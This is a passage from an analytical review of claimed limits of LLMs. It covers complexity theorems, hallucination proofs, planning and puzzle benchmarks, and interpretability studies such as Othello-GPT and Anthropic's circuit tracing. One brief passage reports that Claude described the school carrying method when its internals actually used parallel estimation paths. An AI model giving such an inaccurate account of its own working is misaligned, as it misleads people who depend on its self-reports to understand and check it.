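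Sikka and Sikka considered this reply and gave two reasons for doubting that reasoning models escape the limit. One is that each step is still subject to it. But a long task can consist of many small steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that enough steps can solve any polynomial-time problem. The theorem in *Hallucination Stations* covers tasks that need n³ operations or more, which include polynomial-time problems. The other reason is that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. That is true of tasks whose number of operations grows exponentially, but people and ordinary computers can't do those either.

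The argument also fails for one of the paper's main examples, multiplying two matrices. The usual method needs about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. A prompt that spells out both matrices contains at least 2n² numbers, so N² is at least 4n⁴. For n = 100, the usual method needs about a million multiplications, while N² is at least 400 million. By the paper's own estimate, a single pass includes more than enough operations, although this doesn't show that a model would use them correctly.

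Another example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Comparing it with every alternative would mean examining 19!/2 routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. A standard exact method stores the best way to visit each subset of cities and needs only about 400 million steps (20² × 2²⁰). An agent can write that program and run it on an ordinary computer within minutes, and the program's operations don't count towards the LLM's. Sikka and Sikka accept that systems combining several components can do more than a single LLM, but their theorem explicitly includes agents. Their conclusion is *refuted* for agents, but *standing* for a single pass on tasks that really need more operations than the pass contains.

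### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

A hallucination is a false or made-up statement that a model presents as fact. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no LLM can avoid hallucinations completely. Proofs of this kind use a diagonal argument, which resembles Gödel's construction. Every possible model gets a number, and so does each question in a set of yes-or-no questions. The correct answer to question 1 is defined as the opposite of model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as the opposite of model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

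The reasoning is valid, but it works for any list of computer programs, including ones that have nothing to do with language. It also relies on correct answers chosen to contradict the models. Applying it to ordinary use requires assuming that the facts people ask about are like that, and there is no reason to think so, since facts such as the capital of France don't depend on what a model says.

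Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't cover hallucinations on problems that a model is able to compute. That leaves out most of the hallucinations people worry about, such as invented court cases, which have more to do with how developers train and test models. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that the unavoidable mistakes can be rare. For example, a model that was wrong only about questions longer than a million words would make infinitely many mistakes, yet hardly anyone would ever see one. The claim that every model must make some mistakes is *standing*, but it doesn't specify how often.

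Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, tries to supply a number. He defines the highest reliability that any model can reach on a task as

R* = I(X; Y) ÷ H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X; Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. Suppose someone has chosen one of four equally likely restaurants and asks a model to guess which. H(Y) is 2 bits. If the prompt rules out two of the restaurants, it removes 1 bit, so R* is 1/2.

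This limit has little to do with how LLMs work, since a person who saw only the prompt would face it too. A model can often raise it by asking a question or looking something up. For formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs, R* is 1, because the prompt contains everything needed to determine whether an answer is right. Majumdar's theorem therefore does not rule out perfect performance on the tasks that critics have most often said LLMs cannot do.

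### Proofs that nobody can build human-like AI

The most ambitious of these theorems is about learning. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves as a person might, at least slightly more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues present a proof that this is intractable, meaning that no method could do it in a feasible time.

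The proof shows that a successful method for Dr. Ingenia would also solve a problem that computer scientists consider intractable. The problem starts with a sample of inputs, each paired with a 0 or a 1. Either some short program can predict the 0 or 1 perfectly from the input, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. If Dr. Ingenia's method could learn any pattern that a short program can produce, you could solve the problem by running the method on the sample and checking whether the result beat chance.

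*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on data about human behaviour, but the proof assumes the method must work on almost any data. Computer scientists have long known that no efficient method can learn every pattern. For example, some patterns come from codes designed to be unbreakable. Human behaviour is much more regular than such patterns. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people writing English mostly follow its grammar.

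Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out things that machines already do. The mathematics does not change if one replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that no machine can learn to recognise what is in the photographs, though neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even imply that no machine can learn to tell dark images from light ones.

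One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so data about their behaviour must include patterns that are impossible to learn. Guerzhoy replies that people's memory is too limited to do this in their heads. They use pen and paper, and if the data include what they write down, learning may become much easier. Li and colleagues found something similar when they let transformers write down their steps.

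The proof also requires the program to do only slightly better than chance, which is a surprisingly low standard. LLMs already give humanlike replies in typed conversation far more often than a program choosing replies at random would. Typed conversation isn't all of human behaviour, but this is strong evidence that human behaviour is easier to learn than the proof assumes. The theorem about arbitrary data is *standing*. The conclusion that nobody will create fully human-like cognition by learning from data is also *standing*, but the theorem doesn't support it. Guerzhoy notes that he hasn't proved the opposite.

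Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also call human-level AI mathematically impossible, but for a different reason. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They say this is partly because these systems are non-ergodic, which roughly means that even a very long record of their past isn't enough to predict their future behaviour. They dismiss rising test scores partly because models may have seen the questions in training. That is a reasonable doubt about many tests, but such exposure can't explain AI's 2026 proofs of open problems.

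Their forecast about human-level AI is *standing*, but the argument depends on their unproved premise that a machine must have an accurate model of a complex system to act well in it. People raise children, run companies and sail through storms without being able to predict exactly what will happen, so acting well in such situations can't require a complete model.

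## Pattern matching, not reasoning: tests with plans and puzzles

Theorems about transformers don't show how a trained model solves problems. Since about 2022, many sceptics have argued that it matches patterns. On this view, an LLM has seen a vast number of worked solutions, and when it gets a new problem it retrieves similar ones and blends them instead of applying the rules. Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University call this "approximate retrieval". The bridging premise is that blending old solutions can only solve problems whose solutions resemble those in the training text.

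This argument makes testable predictions, unlike many older versions. Giving a puzzle's pieces unfamiliar names should hurt the performance of a pattern matcher, but not of someone who reasons from the rules. A pattern matcher should also fail once the solution is longer than those it has seen, even though a longer version of a puzzle often needs only more steps of the same kind.

### Long multiplication

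Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks that people solve by combining simple steps: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest total without taking two adjacent ones. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew. They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones, much as the SCAN networks had failed on longer commands. Training it on worked steps didn't fix this.

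The errors also looked like pattern matching. Models often got the first and last digits of a product right and the middle wrong. The last digit of 7 × 49 = 343 depends only on 7 × 9 = 63, so a model can learn to predict it without doing the whole multiplication. In a test with four-digit and two-digit numbers, 82.3 percent of the correct answers followed intermediate steps that contained at least one mistake, which suggests the model hadn't got the answers from those steps.

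This is good evidence about the models of 2023. But Dziri and colleagues also concluded that generating text one token at a time is "a fundamental challenge" that asking for step-by-step solutions cannot resolve. Their supporting proof resembles LeCun's argument but allows for recovery from errors. They assumed that a model could get back to the right answer only by luck, so they took the chance of recovery to be tiny. Reasoning models check their working, so the assumption doesn't hold for them. In September 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, multiplied numbers of up to nine digits with decent accuracy, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four digits.

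The failures were *true of the named system only*, and the claim that written steps can't solve the problem is *refuted*. Accuracy still falls with length. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on choosing numbers from a list and gave them a detailed procedure for doing it. Their accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate.

### Planning with the words changed

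Kambhampati's group built *PlanBench* (2022) to test planning. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, where the model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the logic but changes the words. "Pick up", for example, becomes "attack". A conventional planning program solves both versions equally easily.

The table shows results that Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported for 600 problems with three to five blocks. ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model.)

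| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

Until o1, this was the argument's clearest success. Disguising the words in the problems reduced almost every score to nearly zero. GPT-4 solved only 10 percent of the disguised problems even when the prompt explained how to translate them back.

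The o1-preview model did far better, though it still had the weaknesses the argument predicts. It solved 37 percent of the problems when the researchers replaced the words with random strings, in case the usual disguise had appeared in its training text. It solved 24 percent of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 moves, and it produced full plans for 54 of 100 problems that had no solution. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), found a similar gap in a second type of planning problem, with 94 percent solved in ordinary words and 52 percent in disguise.

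Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp then set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They generated 360 new problems of eight types, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models couldn't use tools, and a program checked every plan. The table compares the models with Scorpion Maidu, a planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

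| System | Solved with ordinary words | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

DeepSeek-R1 solved 41 percent fewer problems when they were disguised, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6 percent fewer. Gemini does not seem to have relied on recognising the problems and recalling familiar solutions. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight types, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, but the disguise reduced its total by seven in those four types and also by seven in the other four. If it had depended on recognising the problem, its total should have dropped much more in the types it failed to recognise.

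Length was also less of an obstacle. Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. A conventional planner is still the sensible choice for problems like these, because it runs on one ordinary processor and often finishes in seconds. But its efficiency is not evidence for the argument that the models are unable to plan.

### School mathematics with new numbers

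In October 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple applied the same idea to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did better on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, perhaps because the originals were in their training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

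The researchers also added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one problem, someone picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, but some models subtracted the five. Such remarks reduced scores by up to 65 percent. The researchers hypothesized that current LLMs "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate steps from their training data.

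The evidence from changing the numbers in questions is weaker than it looks. The paper treats the variation in scores between versions as a sign of fragile reasoning, and notes a gap of more than 12 percentage points between Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores. But a model with an independent 80 percent chance of getting each question right would typically show a gap of about 18 points across 50 sets of 100 questions by luck alone. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalysed 20 of the models and, testing each separately, found a statistically significant effect of the new versions in only 8. Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves found the drop negligible for GPT-4o.

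The results with irrelevant remarks are better evidence, because the errors were large and of the kind expected from a model that uses every number it sees. As a description of the models of 2024, the claim is *true of the named system only*, because these errors showed a real weakness. As a claim about all LLMs, it is *refuted*, because LLMs have since written new proofs in which a computer has verified every step. Mirzadeh and colleagues also likened their definition of reasoning to the Chinese room argument. If "genuine" means the model must understand what it is doing, the claim is *not about behaviour*.

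### The Tower of Hanoi

In Apple's next paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the third peg, then the largest to its destination, then the n − 1 back on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

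The reasoning models, which included DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well with few disks but began to fail at seven or eight and soon got nothing right. Near that point they wrote out less reasoning, although the length limit allowed more. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

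The best-known reply was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote. It made three main objections:

- **Some answers were too long to write.** At about ten tokens per move, 15 disks need some 330,000 tokens, and the models could write only 64,000.
- **Some puzzles had no solution.** In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present. With a boat for three, six or more pairs can't cross.
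- **The models knew the method.** When asked for a short program that solves 15 disks, they usually wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible crossings and the tests with more than 12 disks, but they answered the first objection well. Eight disks need only 255 moves, which fit easily within the limit, and the first mistake typically came at around move 40. Lawsen had also noticed that the models failed well before they ran out of space, and suggested that they cut their answers short, but that can't explain an illegal move at move 40.

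But a sudden collapse doesn't show that a model isn't reasoning. Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right 99.5 percent of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so a steady rate of small errors looks like a collapse on a plot of accuracy against the number of disks. *A model of errors in transformers* tested this kind of explanation. It gave models a simple rule for choosing each move, numbered the disks randomly to prevent them from reciting a memorised solution, and asked for only the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle. Accuracy fell with the number of moves in the way its theory of accumulating errors predicts.

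Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went further and solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for one move at a time and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the vote picks the right move with probability

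1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 100 million moves, so the chance of solving the whole 20-disk puzzle is about 99 percent. Fairly small models without long reasoning were good enough. But people had split the task into steps beforehand, so the result shows that LLMs can carry out a long procedure reliably, but doesn't show that they can devise one.

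Small random slips don't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that such crossings are rarer on the web, which would support the pattern-matching view. But the crossing also offers more choices at each move, so it may just be harder.

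*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on solvable crossings. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but had trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a much shorter puzzle with far fewer safe moves. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still struggled at about eight disks even when it had to give only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer wasn't the whole problem there either.

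In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy dropped sharply in nine kinds of puzzle as the puzzles became more complex, though stronger models such as GPT-5 Pro often stayed accurate at higher complexity. They argue that real reasoning should get worse gradually and that an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. But their paper also gives the formula behind the table above, which predicts an abrupt drop even for a model with a small, constant error rate.

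The finding that each tested model fails beyond some puzzle size still stands, but people would probably fail too if they had to write out a thousand moves without a mistake. The suggestion of a fundamental barrier has little support, because the point of failure keeps moving and voting can push it past a million moves.

### Puzzles designed to be new

In 2019 François Chollet, a French AI researcher, designed ARC-AGI-1, a test that a system should not be able to pass by retrieving stored patterns. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet kept the final test puzzles private. He expected LLMs to do badly because he thought they stored many small procedures and could retrieve one that fit, but couldn't put together a new one on the spot.

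Chollet was right for five years. GPT-4o scored about 5 percent on the puzzles, which most people find fairly easy. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with about 170 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles but none of the private ones. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. He said o3 was doing something GPT-4 could not, and guessed that it searched through possible chains of thought until it found one that worked, in effect writing a new program for each puzzle.

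His foundation, ARC Prize, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The public version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 3 percent on it, but by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 percent.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning.

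ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it solved a game. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize doesn't regard this as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals. It had said before the test that a top score wouldn't be proof. But the games were new to the model, so it can't have retrieved their solutions.

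### Whether reasoning models are still LLMs

Defenders of the argument can reply that it was about LLMs, and that o1 and its successors are a different kind of system. Valmeekam and colleagues took this position within about a week of o1-preview's release, calling the model "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs" and describing it as an approximate reasoner instead of an approximate retriever.

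They had not made this exception in advance. Earlier in 2024, Kambhampati's group had argued in the title of a paper that LLMs can't plan but can help with planning. The group proposed pairing the LLM with a separate program that checks each plan. The models that Corrêa and colleagues tested worked without such a checker. Valmeekam and colleagues could only speculate about how o1 worked, but DeepSeek published the design of R1 a few months later. R1 is the company's ordinary LLM, DeepSeek-V3, with more training, mostly reinforcement learning. It has the same layers and still writes one token at a time.

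Chollet has a better claim to have predicted this. By mid-2024 he was arguing that progress on his test would come from combining neural networks with a search for new programs while the system works on a puzzle. Reasoning models do something like this when they try an idea, reject it and try another. But he had expected programmers to build the search, whereas R1 learned to try alternatives through training.

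Apple's researchers can't use this defence, because *GSM-Symbolic* included o1-preview and o1-mini among the LLMs it tested, and *The Illusion of Thinking* was about reasoning models.

The narrower claim that an LLM can't reliably solve problems unlike those in its training text without long working is *standing*. GPT-4.1 solved none of the disguised planning problems, and as of March 2026 LLMs that answered directly still did badly even on ARC-AGI-1. The original claim that LLMs cannot plan or solve new kinds of puzzle is *refuted*, because reasoning models are LLMs in every respect that the argument mentioned.

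A reasoning model may still only match patterns at each step, having learned in training which step tends to help in which situation. But a person doing long multiplication also recalls a memorised table at each step. If a system can combine familiar steps into a plan that was not in its training data, their familiarity is no reason to expect the plan to fail.

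## What next-token training leaves in a model: predictions that held and evidence from inside

Most of the arguments so far concluded from how a model works that there was something it could never do. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) drew a more modest conclusion from the same premise. They predicted that LLMs would do better when the right answer is probable text and when the task is common on the web, even where probability shouldn't matter.

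One of their tests was a cipher called rot-13, which shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", and there is only one correct way to decode it. By Bayes' rule, a model that looks for the most probable output is looking for the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable the candidate is as ordinary text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. A trained network only estimates the first factor, so the second can tip it toward a wrong answer. When GPT-4 decoded a sentence saying that some names "were chanted for security reasons", it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". This could happen if, by the model's estimate, "chanted" fit the code ten times as well as "changed",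 but "changed" was a hundred times as likely in such a sentence. The product of the two factors would then favor "changed" by ten to one.

The table shows some of GPT-4's scores.

| Task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% (probable sentence) | 13% (improbable sentence) |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% (probable answer) | 53% (improbable answer) |
| Swapping each "a" or "the" with the word before it | 83% (probable answer) | 2% (improbable answer) |
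| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% (common variant) | 23% (rare variant) |

GPT-4 also scored at least 50 percent on shift ciphers with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones on the web, but less than 3 percent on every other shift, even though a person who can decode one shift can decode them all.

Reinforcement learning weakened these effects but did not remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1-preview's score on rot-13 still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable. It did almost equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but did worse on the rare versions when they made the tasks harder. For instance, it was worse at sorting words in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order when every word began with "i". Larger models should also have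 less trouble with rare tasks, since *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) found that models learn tasks in order of frequency and that larger models learn the rare ones much better.

Language models still tended towards common answers in 2026. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models a string of identical items and asked how many there were. The typical model could count reliably to about 50 and the best to 627. Answers that were off by more than ten tended to be round numbers, as we would expect if models fall back on what people usually write. However, people who lose count also guess round numbers. Across 77 models that can either reason or answer directly, reasoning took about 224 times as many tokens but didn't change the median limit. Dai and Fan think this is because a model can't specify in writing which of many identical items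 it means. A model that can run code avoids the problem by counting the items with a one-line program.

### Facts learned in one direction

An LLM can learn a fact and be unable to use it in reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on facts about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model supplied the right name 96.7 percent of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name. Training on facts that put the name first produced the opposite pattern, and the model then gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when prompted with the description.

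Next-token training explains this well. Training on the sentence about Hawthorne makes his name more probable after the title but doesn't make the title more probable after his name. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested the explanation with Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model. Ordinary next-token training again gave scores near zero on reversed questions. They then hid parts of each training sentence and had the model restore them, so it sometimes had to predict the beginning from the end. This raised its score on facts about invented celebrities to 45 percent. The score fell to zero when they never hid the beginning.

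The reversal curse applies only to facts that appear in only one order in a model's training data. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 had no trouble reversing a fact in its prompt. When it had to recall facts from training, it named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but named the celebrity, given the parent, only 33 percent of the time. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly reduced the problem by also training on reversed text. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that models which fill in missing words in any order have the problem too, though to a lesser degree, so predicting from left to right isn't the only cause.

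It is harder to say how much this matters for the largest models of 2026, because the clearest recent tests used small models and well-known facts appear on the web in both orders. The effect is probably strongest for obscure facts, which a model with a search tool can look up.

### Letters inside tokens

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that a model receives tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek's models, for instance, read "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K. But this doesn't make counting impossible. As *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out, a model could learn how many of each letter every token contains and add them up. The number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is

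1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The correct answer is 1. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and got it right.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested how tokens affect the ability of eight open models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, to count the characters in a string. Without reasoning, the models counted correctly for 97.7 percent of single-token English words but only 46.2 percent of those with six or more tokens. With reasoning, the scores were 100 and 75 percent. Words with more tokens are also longer, which could explain some of the drop. But random strings of the same lengths were often easier than English words, although models have seen far fewer of them. Random strings break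 into smaller tokens, with about 1.9 characters each compared with 3.2 for English, so the model has fewer letters to keep track of within each token.

Asking how many Rs are in "strawberry" is no longer a useful test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading chatbots answered correctly by November 2025, but that small changes, such as misspelling the word with an extra R, could still lead them to answer incorrectly. It also presents evidence that developers had trained models on the question.

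### Why models guess

In a paper mainly about hallucinations, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech start with facts that follow no pattern, like birthdays. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so it must have seen the date. They prove that after pre-training alone, a model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should invent at least about a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

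Facts that appear only once matter because Turing showed that, in a random sample, the share of observations that occur only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. Many such facts therefore suggest that many others don't appear at all. The proof assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things are true, as they tend to after pre-training.

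Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average on such a test, while an honest "I don't know" is worth nothing. They suggest taking off points for wrong answers and telling the model so. If a wrong answer costs 9 points, a guess that is right with probability p earns on average

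p − 9(1 − p)

points, which is positive only if p is more than 0.9.

The proof behind this explanation covers any system fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues remark that people also produce one word at a time. They also reject the conclusion of the proofs discussed earlier, that hallucination is inevitable, except for models with only pre-training. A system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Current models are far from that standard, but they can hallucinate less. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's references are easier to verify when it reasons for longer.

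These predictions only identify conditions that make errors more common, so none of them is a deflationary argument. Errors increase when the answer is an improbable text, when a question reverses the order seen in training, when tokens hide many letters, or when a fact is rare. McCoy and colleagues explicitly claim that "X is harder than Y" for LLMs, not that LLMs can't do X. Better models haven't overturned the predictions because a new model can make far fewer mistakes on both probable and improbable sentences and still make more on the improbable ones. Because the predictions are comparative, they help a user decide which answers to check but can't be used to estimate how many will be wrong.

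### How to look inside a model

All of this evidence comes from comparing questions with answers. But many deflationary arguments assume that training on prediction leaves nothing inside a model except statistics about which words go together. Researchers can check this assumption with two methods.

In probing, they run a model on many inputs and record the vector h that it computes at some layer. They then train a small classifier to read a property of the input from the vector, for example by calculating

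score = w · h + b

and answering "yes" if the score is positive. If the classifier works on new inputs, the vector contains information about the property. But the model may not use that information. In an intervention, researchers therefore change the vector so that the property reads differently and check whether the model's output changes to match.

Dai and Fan's study of counting shows why it matters to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. In six open models, a probe could read the number of items fairly accurately from the vector at the end of the prompt. Changing the number there made almost no difference to the answer, but in three of the models, changing it at the positions of the items did alter the answer. A model can also encode information correctly and still fail to use it. Several small models tested in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) did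 little better than chance at counting letters because later layers suppressed the counts that early layers had encoded.

### A board inside a list of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal about once in 10,000 times. It did almost as well on games that began with an opening move left out of its training, so it hadn't just memorised games.

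Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes were wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for probes trained on a network with random weights. When the researchers edited the model's internal vectors to flip a disc, its predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions no real game could reach. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the model stores the board in a simpler form than the first probes suggested, marking discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

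Othello-GPT refutes the general claim that training on next-token prediction can produce only statistics about which tokens go together. Keeping track of the board helps predict the next move, and the model learned to do so during training. But Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, unlike the text an LLM learns from.

### Rhymes, sums and line breaks

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced parts of the model with an approximation made of simpler components, many of which represented recognisable concepts. They traced which components influenced which, then tested the results by intervening in the original model.

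Researchers asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude wrote the first word of the second line, components for "rabbit" were already active, and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". A model that outputs one token at a time can therefore choose a word in advance and write towards it. Pre-training favors this because a good guess at how a line of verse will end makes the middle easier to predict.

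Claude used parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the sum is between 90 and 99 and ends in 5, it must be 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, so its explanation was poor evidence of what it had done.

The study also adds to Kalai and colleagues' explanation of hallucinations. Claude has a default path that makes it decline to answer, and recognising a name switches that path off. If Claude recognises the name but has learned too little about the person, it may make something up.

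A second Anthropic study, from October 2025, examined how the same model decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model must count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. The researchers found that the model represents the character count as a position along a curve in the space of its vectors, and that attention units compare this with a similar curve for the line width. They could disrupt the counting by inserting the characters "@@", which have a special role in records of changes to computer code. A model that receives only tokens can learn to count characters when this helps it predict text, so tokens can't be the only reason models miscount letters.

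These findings come from selected examples. Anthropic said its tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the model may not process the rest in an equally orderly way.

### Rules of thumb instead of general laws

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found something much less like a general method when they studied how Llama 3 and several other LLMs do short sums (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024). A small share of the units accounted for most of the models' performance, and each followed a simple rule of thumb. One might respond when the result lies between 150 and 180, for example, and another when a number is even. Each makes some answers slightly more probable, and the right answer ends up most probable because many rules favour it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". Switching off the units for one rule mainly harmed performance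 on the sums to which that rule applied.

This is compatible with Anthropic's findings, since a rough estimate and a rule for the last digit are also heuristics. It may also explain why the models that Dziri and colleagues tested often got only the middle digits of a product wrong. Rules about size help with the first digits and rules about endings help with the last, but neither kind helps much with the middle ones.

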